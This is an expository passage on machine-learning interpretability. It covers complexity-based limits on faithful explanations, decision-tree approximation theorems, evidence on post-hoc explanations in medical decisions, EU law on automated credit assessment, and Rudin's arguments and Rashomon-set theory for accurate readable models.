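Rao's main policy claim is that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof relies on the error growing with the gap in complexity, but the limit on the worst error doesn't depend on the gap. In the example with 65,000 exceptions, the gap is a million bits and the error is 0.006 per cent, which many regulators might consider negligible. Rao does prove the narrower claim that if a model's shortest program is too long for people to understand, no explanation that they can understand will match it on every input.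 It would be impossible to comply with a law that required a complete and readable explanation of such a model.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Rao compares an explanation with a model, whatever the model is for. Suzuki and Wang also consider how well the model performs. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold at once, which they call a quadrilemma:

- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program produces the right outputs from the inputs.
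- The AI performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang consider the length of an explanation instead. A short explanation may still be obscure, but nobody can take in one that is too long. For example, a model's parameters and code together describe its behaviour completely, but seven billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, take up 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at a normal speed would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take 14 years.

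Complete faithfulness has a strict definition. The AI gives each possible output y some probability Q(y|x) when the input is x. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate all these probabilities from it to any precision. For explanations in binary code, the theorem then states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is small when the AI gives the right output a high probability. |e| is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant.

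The proof builds such a program. The explanation supplies the probabilities needed to give likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones, so that the code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The program combines the explanation, the code for y and a fixed decoder, which together produce y from x. The shortest program that produces y from x can't be longer than this one, so the inequality follows. The logarithm on the left accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

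The proof is sound, but the inequality is weak when applied to one input at a time. A program can always contain the output it prints, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. If the output is a yes or no about re-arrest, that length is one bit, and the theorem sets no useful minimum length for the explanation. Even if the output is a page of text, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the page.

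The limit can become much stronger if we treat many cases as one. Suppose a model is asked for the birth dates of 10,000 people, spread randomly over a century. Each date takes about 15.2 bits, so the full list takes about 152,000. If the model knows every date, the first term is close to zero and a completely faithful explanation needs roughly 152,000 bits, apart from the constant, because anyone could recover the dates from it. A model that guesses dates at random can be explained in one line, but it performs poorly.

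The theorem requires a long explanation only when the right answers are predictable but follow no short rule, as with a large collection of arbitrary facts. If the outputs were coin tosses, no model could predict them, so the performance term alone would account for all of C(y|x), and the theorem would allow a very short explanation.

Suzuki and Wang don't give the value of the constant c, which is negative and includes three times the length of the interpreter. If the explanation is in English, the interpreter must turn English sentences into exact probabilities, and nobody knows how long such a program would be. If it took a billion bits, the theorem would put no limit on the explanation until the complexity of the outputs passed three billion bits. The interpreter could even contain the whole network, and a single character would then count as a completely faithful explanation. The inequality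 would still hold, because c would include the network's length.

Nobody can check whether a particular task is complex enough for the theorem to matter. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure of complexity has little hope of being computable in practice. They hypothesize that no short program can write good text, because programs wrote poorly before large language models, but they say that calculation can't confirm this.

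The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave slightly inexact ones to future work. One of their results shows how much difference a tiny error can make. They start with a simple set of probabilities and shift a very small amount of probability between two outputs, one of which takes a very long program to describe. This shift can make the probabilities as complex as we like, but a model that uses the simple version still performs almost as well as the best possible one.

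The theorem therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that has stored many facts, but it doesn't follow for a model that estimates risk from a few variables.

### Approximating a classifier with a decision tree

Kolmogorov complexity allows any program as an explanation, including ones nobody could follow. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the form of the explanation and allows it to make some errors. The model to be explained is a yes-or-no classifier. The explanation is a decision tree built from a chosen set of simple tests, such as "is income above 30,000?", and its size is its depth, the largest number of tests it can take to reach an answer.

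They ask how deep the tree must be to disagree with the classifier on no more than a share ε of inputs. The answer could depend on ε and on the data distribution, which is how often each input occurs. Their main theorem covers sets of tests that are simple in a technical sense, as straight cuts through the data are. For any classifier and any such set, exactly one of three things is true:

1. **Impossible.** For some data distribution and some ε, no tree is close enough.
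2. **Possible, with no bound on depth.** A tree exists for every distribution and every ε, but no formula based on ε alone limits its depth for all distributions, even if the formula only has to hold once ε is small enough.
3. **Possible at a constant depth.** One number limits the depth for every distribution and every ε.

By the theorem, if any formula limits the depth, then a constant does too. This rules out cases in between, such as a tree that needs one more level each time ε halves.

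Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that labels points positive if they lie inside a ball. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc of radius 1.

Suppose first that the tests can only be vertical cuts, such as "is x greater than 0.5?". The point (0, 0) is inside the disc and (0, 2) is outside, but they have the same x, so every test gives the same answer for both. If half the data are at each point, every tree, however deep, is wrong half of the time, so this is the impossible case.

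If a tree can use straight cuts at any angle (half-spaces), it can draw a polygon around the disc, and more sides give a closer fit. But the data may crowd into a thin ring around the disc's edge, with half the points just inside the disc and half just outside. Each side of the polygon crosses the ring only briefly. Along most of the ring, points on both sides of the disc's edge therefore get the same answer, and about half of the answers are wrong. Adding sides fixes this for one ring, but the new polygon fails in the same way on a thinner ring. So although every distribution has a tree that fits it well, no fixed depth is enough for all distributions.

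The last case uses the same cuts but assumes a margin, a gap around the disc that contains no data. A polygon whose sides all lie inside the gap makes no errors, wherever the rest of the data are. The number of sides needed depends on the width of the gap, as the table shows. A tree can first use cuts through the centre to find which sector a point is in, and then test one side of the polygon, so the number of questions grows slowly with the number of sides.

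| Width of the gap | Sides needed | Depth that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 223 | 9 |

The margin matters because it keeps the data away from the curved boundary. Many real classifiers have no such margin. A bank may have many applicants just above and just below its loan threshold, and the theorem then gives no constant depth for a curved boundary. A small tree may still sort the bank's own applicants easily, since they are only one distribution and the second case concerns the worst possible distribution.

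A constant depth can also be impractical. In the example with a margin, the depth depends on the width of the gap and the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, with a gap of 0.01, the solid that replaces the polygon needs more than 360 million flat faces.

The proof shows why no case lies between the second and third. Bressan and colleagues ask whether some fixed depth is enough to do slightly better than a coin toss on every distribution. If not, every depth has a distribution on which it fails. Mixing these distributions with weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on gives a single distribution on which any proposed limit fails.

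If a fixed depth is enough, a result from game theory shows that, for any finite set of inputs, some way of drawing these shallow trees at random gives each input the right answer more than half of the time. A majority vote among enough of the trees is then right on every input in the set. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, then a copy of the third to every end point of the second, and so on, turns the vote into a single tree. For example, five trees of depth 2 become one of depth 10. The number of trees in the vote doesn't depend on ε or on the distribution, so neither does the final depth. Using a finite set that represents the whole distribution closely enough extends the result to all inputs.

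That argument requires the tests to be simple, meaning that there is a limit to how many points they can divide in every possible way. This limit is called the VC dimension, and for straight cuts in the plane it is three. For sets of tests with no such limit, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), and they leave open whether a constant depth would be enough.

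The constant limits the depth, but the tree may change with ε. In one of their examples, the inputs are whole numbers and the classifier outputs yes only for 0. Half of the data are 0, a quarter are 1, an eighth are 2 and so on. Each available test checks whether a number is between 1 and some n. One test is enough for any ε, and with n = 10 the tree is wrong for one input in 2,048. But a smaller ε needs a larger n, so no single tree works for every ε.

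The theorem shows that a tree exists but not how to find it. Bressan and colleagues explicitly do not address how much data and computation the search would take. Searching for symbolic expressions raises the same problem.

The three cases extend to other measures of size, including the number of operations in a logical formula built from the tests. This brings the theorem closer to symbolic expressions, but it still covers only yes-or-no classifiers and combinations of tests with "and", "or" and "not". It does not cover formulas that add, multiply or take sines to predict a number.

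The choice of tests can matter more than the number of them. The disc needs deep trees only because the tests are straight cuts. If the tests may include curves such as x² + y² ≤ 1, a single test describes the disc exactly, with or without a margin.

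## What is an inexact explanation still good for?

If a model has no short and exact explanation, its users must do without one or accept one that is partly wrong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors predict what a system will do, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

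Functional understanding is the ability to predict a system's behavior without knowing its inner workings. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor who can do this has some idea of how much weight to give the output, even if the explanation describes the model's calculation incorrectly.

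In a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

Their claim about justification is more modest. An explanation doesn't show that a diagnosis is correct, but a doctor can combine it with other evidence, such as how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and which cases it handles badly.

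Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and hospitals rely on those experts anyway. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. One possible reason is that a hospital may be able to replace a black box with a readable calculation, which it can't do with a doctor's intuition.

They concede that a good justification may not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager turns down a technical upgrade, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but the manager will still refuse if someone raises the money.

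### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Scientists often use a model to learn about the world and may not care how the model itself works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. Physicists and biologists already learn from simplified models they know are partly false.

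Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The explanations showed that the best network relied on other cell types and on nerve structures. They also led the researchers to measure the distance between islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells, and nearby fat cells. This distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

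The evidence for that finding is the measured distance, which would be the same even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. A bad explanation would have led the researchers to waste some measurements.

Oh also argues that accepting a simplified account of a network is like accepting a readable model, which is a simplified account of the world. Either kind of model can be wrong about the world, but a post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the network, and the comparison leaves out this added source of error. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on one case study and gives no measure of how inexact an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

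### When a local explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether a user can learn anything about a model's other predictions from an explanation of one. The user starts with a class of models that the black box might belong to. The prediction rules out every model that gives a different output for that input, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it has some chance of ruling out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before the explanation.

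For example, suppose a smooth model outputs 6 at x = 2, and its slope is always between −10 and 10. The output at x = 2.1 must then be between 5 and 7. Learning that the slope at x = 2 is exactly 3 doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately. But if the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of x, the output at x = 2.1 must be between 6.295 and 6.305.

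The same pattern holds for other methods. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but they become informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would reverse a decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". If it is the smallest such change, it is informative, because every applicant who differs from this one by less gets the same decision. Practical software finds a nearby change without guaranteeing that it is the smallest, so for a complex model the user learns the decision at one extra point and nothing about the points around it. Collecting any number of these explanations doesn't solve the problem.

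This test is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. An engineer who knows that similar networks are usually smooth could reasonably learn something from a slope. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee much, since an explanation can count as informative while ruling out very little. Günther and colleagues accept uninformative explanations as rough guides for exploring data or debugging. For high-risk decisions, they want users to also be told how complex or stable the model is.

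### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

One experiment with radiologists is weak evidence for a general claim about accuracy. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

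In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations added. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of image, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Practice may account for part of the gain, because they saw the same images both times. The AI had also learned from explanations written by dermatologists, so the study is weaker evidence for methods that explain an ordinary black box afterwards.

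In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three received different kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

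But asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers, raising its accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the results still favoured the reasoning. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, the reasoning had no significant effect, but this also removed cases where AI advice might have mattered most.

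A third group saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw a single diagnosis.

Several other experiments found no benefit:

- **Brain scans.** *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with saliency maps as well. The last difference was not statistically significant.
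- **Tutoring.** In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' responses with help from GPT-4. Neither of two styles of explanation significantly affected their performance, and both made them slower.
- **Shapley values.** *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations made analysts more confident but no more accurate.

Explanations can also do harm. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data.

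Explanations can raise people's average accuracy without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and explanations make people 5 points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 3 points, but people accept more of the wrong answers. Analysing the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong shows this difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for advice with written explanations, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does it for visual puzzles.

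| Experiment | AI's answer | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | right | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | wrong | 33.7% | 33.7% |

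Only the increase in the first row is statistically significant. Neither experiment shows that explanations helped people catch errors, the benefit Senoner and colleagues reported.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for the mixed results: an explanation helps when it supplies relevant information that the person lacks. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation helped people detect deceptive writing, but they added little to what people could already see when judging whether a text was positive or negative. This may also be why explanations helped in a much larger experiment, reported in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), in which 4,302 members of the public classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

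Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing overreliance by making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. But in one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

### When people need the actual reasons

An inexact explanation does the least harm when users can check it before acting on it. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word and run the classifier again. A biologist can test an explanation by measuring the tissue. A wrong explanation wastes time, but the conclusion depends on the test.

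Someone who has been refused a loan usually can't run the bank's model. If an inexact explanation lists existing debt as the reason, the applicant may pay off the debt and be refused again. To contest the decision or change its outcome, the applicant needs to know what the model actually did with the data.

European law gives people some right to this information. Rudin noted that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union was more specific in its February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

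The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let her understand which of her personal data the assessment used and how. A surrogate that matches the outputs but uses different variables would not meet this standard.

However, the ruling doesn't require a full account of the calculation. The court said that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, so even a company with a short formula may have to explain it in plain language. The court suggested telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company can learn this by running the model on altered data, which gives a true answer for those cases without describing the model's inner steps. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator,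 which decides how much the customer may see.

One of Rudin's proposals goes further than requiring explanations and would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Organisations that sold black boxes would be accountable if such a model existed. Since a company can't easily charge for each use of a public formula, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model. Rudin expects the ban to stop companies from selling re-arrest predictions and possibly credit scores, but warns that applying it too broadly could keep companies out of fields where machine learning would benefit society.

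A weaker proposal would let organisations introduce a black box but require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. They would have to try building a readable model, and the public could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy, if any, was worth the loss of transparency. But an organisation that wants to sell its black box has little reason to try hard. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to encourage care, but outsiders could criticise a poor attempt much more effectively if they had the data to build a better model.

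The defenders' evidence doesn't settle whether either of Rudin's proposed rules is a good idea. That depends on how a black box compares with a readable model, whereas experiments such as those of Senoner and Chanda compare AI advice with and without an explanation.

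## Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) thought that a readable model usually has to be less accurate, because accurate prediction generally needs complex methods. He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better.

Much of the evidence came from decision trees. Breiman graded a single tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and predicts the answer that most of them give. He gave forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, because it is nearly impossible to follow 100 trees at once. When he compared the two on ten data sets, the forest made fewer errors on all of them. These are five of the results.

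| Data set | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman's advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model, which is the post-hoc approach.

DARPA, which funds research for the US Department of Defense, started a programme on the same assumption. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate extreme and decision trees at the explainable one. A well-known chart from the programme plots families of models by performance and explainability, and shows the more explainable families performing worse.

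Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on any data. Its axes have no units, and it doesn't show which problem the models were solving. Gunning and Aha also print the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* and call it "notional".

Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed data set. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The team could have trained a black box on the corrected data afterwards, but Rudin reports that the most accurate models they found had few variables.

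### What counts as simple

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman had a narrow idea of simplicity. His simple models were linear models and trees built by CART, an algorithm he and colleagues published in 1984. Other models are just as readable and can be much more accurate.

CART builds a tree one question at a time, always picking the question that best separates the outcomes, and later prunes branches that don't help. It doesn't search for the best tree as a whole, so its tree can be less accurate than another of the same size. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is "yes", and all four combinations are equally common. Neither input helps predict the outcome on its own. A third input, c, matches the outcome 60 per cent of the time. CART therefore starts with c, and if it can ask only one more question,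 it stays at 60 per cent accuracy, although a tree that asks about a and then b is always right.

Computers in 1984 weren't powerful enough to search for the best tree, but current programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Rudin concludes that Breiman confused the limits of CART with the limits of decision trees. This could explain part of Breiman's gap, but it's unclear how much, because Rudin doesn't repeat the ten comparisons using modern trees.

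A linear model that uses age must change the score by the same amount for each extra year. Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which that is appropriate. The risk of re-arrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off.

A generalized additive model can follow that shape because it has a separate curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

E[y] is the average outcome for people with the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. β₀ is a constant, and fᵢ is the curve for input i. The function g converts the average outcome to a scale on which the curves can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

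Rudin gives an example in which the curves are steps. It is a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, people aged 40 or over lose one, and earlier arrests add points. The risks in the score's table are the ones we get if the log-odds equal the points minus 1. For people with no earlier arrests, this gives:

| Age | Points | Log-odds | Risk |
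|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 45 | −1 | −2 | 11.9% |

Anyone can work out the score by hand, but a computer chose the inputs and the points by solving a hard optimization problem. Rudin mentions a doctor who spent months trying to build a score like this by adding, removing and rounding variables.

### Three rules and COMPAS

To find a model that is both small and accurate, a program can search for the lowest value of

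share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

This is a version of the penalised objective from the first section. The size of a rule list is the number of rules in it, and λ is how much training accuracy the designer would give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. For example, a list with three rules and an error of 34 per cent scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. If a fourth rule cuts the error to 33.5 per cent, the total rises to 0.375, so the program keeps three rules.

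The program CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) finds the list with the lowest total. It doesn't have to check every list, because its designers proved theorems that let it discard large groups of them at once. On the data from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica used to study COMPAS, it took less than a minute to find this list for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
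2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is the default and doesn't count as a rule. Rudin reports that, in Broward County, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of predicting arrests that don't happen and of missing arrests that do. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, whereas the list uses only age, sex and the number of earlier offences.

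The shorter list also gives people fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk enters each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items. Test data may not include these mistakes, so a comparison could make the longer questionnaire look more accurate than it would be in practice.

The result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would be readable if its maker published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that a short list can match the best complex model. To support that claim, Rudin cites other studies in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning methods.

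Credit scoring provides a more direct test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted whether people would repay a loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, got between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent of cases right on these data, and that an additive model was the most accurate.

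### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Results like these could be luck, so Rudin looks for a general reason, starting with another idea from Breiman's paper. Breiman noticed that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If a data set has 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on new data.

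The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest. For a tolerance θ, a model f is in the set if

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If the set is large and varied, it may well include a model that people can read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this. They compare a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class might be all linear models, and the simpler one might be linear models with a few whole-number weights. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ. The argument has four steps:

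1. Many models in the complex class have nearly the lowest error, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. The set is large enough to contain a ball, which means some model f and every other model in the class within a distance δ of it.
3. The simpler class approximates the complex one closely, so that every good complex model has a simple model within δ.
4. The simple model nearest to f is therefore inside the ball. Everything in the ball is in the Rashomon set, so the error of this simple model is within θ of the lowest.

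If the set has room for several balls that don't overlap, each one contains a different simple model.

Step 3 is easiest to see with a single curve. Suppose a complex model's predicted risk rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with age. A staircase of ten flat steps can follow that curve to within 0.05 everywhere. A staircase of 100 steps could follow it to within 0.005 but would be harder to read.

The theorem also assumes that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error. In symbols, if two models are δ apart, their errors differ by at most K·δ for some fixed K. Without this condition, a simple model could be very close to a good complex one and still predict badly.

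Under these two assumptions, the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, and the neighbour's error is at most K·δ higher. If K·δ is no more than θ, the neighbour is in the Rashomon set. The assumptions alone then guarantee at least one accurate simple model, and the size of the set affects only how many such models there are.

A large set of good models matters more if only some complex models have simple neighbours. Semenova and colleagues consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, a sample of 459 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Real classes of simple models aren't random samples, though, and every model in them could be far from the good ones.

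Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and data. They suggest running several standard algorithms as an indirect check. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a readable model is worth the effort.

They tested this on 38 data sets, using decision trees with up to seven levels to estimate how common good models were. On the data sets where good models were most common, the accuracies of five algorithms were within about 5 percentage points of each other. The tolerance θ was also 5 points, which is generous. On Breiman's breast cancer data, the single tree was only 3 points less accurate than the forest but made twice as many errors.

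### How noise makes room for simple models

Outcomes in people's lives are often noisy. Two people with the same age and criminal record may differ in whether they find a job, and one may be arrested again while the other isn't. This noise limits every model's accuracy and shrinks the differences between models.

Suppose a true function gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every case, but chance flips a share ρ of the recorded outcomes, or labels. A simpler model disagrees with the true function on a share d of cases. Where the two agree, the simpler model matches the label unless chance has flipped it, which gives an accuracy of 1 − ρ. Where they disagree, it matches the label only if chance has flipped it, which gives ρ. Its overall accuracy is

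(1 − d)(1 − ρ) + dρ = (1 − ρ) − d(1 − 2ρ)

The true function's accuracy is 1 − ρ, and the simpler model's is lower by d(1 − 2ρ). The table shows this difference when the two disagree on 5 per cent of cases (d = 0.05).

| Share of labels flipped | True function | Simpler model | Gap in points | Disagreement that costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 86% | 4 | 1.25% |
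| 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 2.5 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 59% | 1 | 5% |

The last column shows how noise enlarges the Rashomon set. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a model can disagree with the true function on at most 1 per cent of cases when there is no noise, but on up to 5 per cent when noise randomly flips 40 per cent of the labels.

Noise also makes the gap hard to detect. In a test on 1,000 cases with 40 per cent of labels flipped, the two models would disagree on about 50. On average, the true function would match the label in 30 of these and the simpler model in 20. Fifty coin tosses give 30 or more heads about one time in ten, so this result would be weak evidence that the true function is better.

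However, the gap stays the same as a share of the accuracy a model can gain over a coin toss. Without noise, the true function is 50 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, and the simpler model loses 5 of those points. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the true function is 10 points more accurate, and the simpler model loses 1, which is also a tenth. A one-point gap still means 1,000 more wrong predictions for every 100,000 people.

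The calculation assumes that the labels are equally noisy in all cases. If the labels are reliable in the 5 per cent of cases where the models disagree, the simpler model loses the full 5 points of accuracy, however noisy the other cases are. This could happen if a rare disease has clear symptoms that a short rule ignores.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another effect of noise, which arises because models learn from a limited number of cases. Noise first increases the variance of a model's errors, a measure of how much its score depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. A model with an error rate of e has a variance of e(1 − e), so one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.05. Randomly flipping 40 per cent of the labels raises its error rate to 41 per cent and its variance to 0.24.

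The training score then becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new cases, because a complex model can improve its score by fitting the flipped labels, which doesn't help it predict. Analysts who check their models on held-out data will notice this and switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues argue that good models make up a larger share of that simpler class, so an even simpler class may well contain one too.

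They support several of these steps with experiments. When they flipped more labels in four data sets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels in 12 data sets, and the number of small trees that performed almost as well as the best one rose on average. They say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and that they have no tight theoretical bounds.

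The amount of data also matters. A complex model that overfits 1,000 noisy cases may not overfit a million, because the flipped labels are more likely to cancel out. A simple model that is more accurate than a complex one on a small data set could therefore be less accurate on a larger one.

### Fitting outcomes and imitating a model

Noise leaves room for a simpler model only when that model predicts the outcomes themselves. If the target is a trained network's output, there is usually no noise, because the network gives the same output for the same input. Rudin and colleagues say that this is why approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between simplicity and fit, while predicting real, noisy outcomes generally doesn't. They cite a 2019 paper by Kleinberg and Mullainathan for a discussion of the trade-off.

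Suppose that a network has learned the true function exactly and that a short expression disagrees with it on 5 per cent of cases. If noise flips 40 per cent of the labels at random, the same formula gives an accuracy of 60 per cent for the network and 59 per cent for the expression. But the expression's fidelity to the network is 95 per cent at any level of noise, because fidelity compares the outputs of the two models and doesn't depend on the labels.

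If the network and the expression are equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases, they disagree even more often, like the two classifiers in the first section.

The Rashomon argument therefore supports only the claim that a formula can predict outcomes as well as a network. It gives no reason to expect high fidelity to the network, and a large Rashomon set is a reason to expect low fidelity, since accurate models can disagree. A short formula can still imitate the network faithfully if the network's function is simple, as with the million-parameter network for |x|. The three cases in the theorem by Bressan and colleagues show that whether a small decision tree can closely approximate a network depends on the kinds of tests the tree may use.

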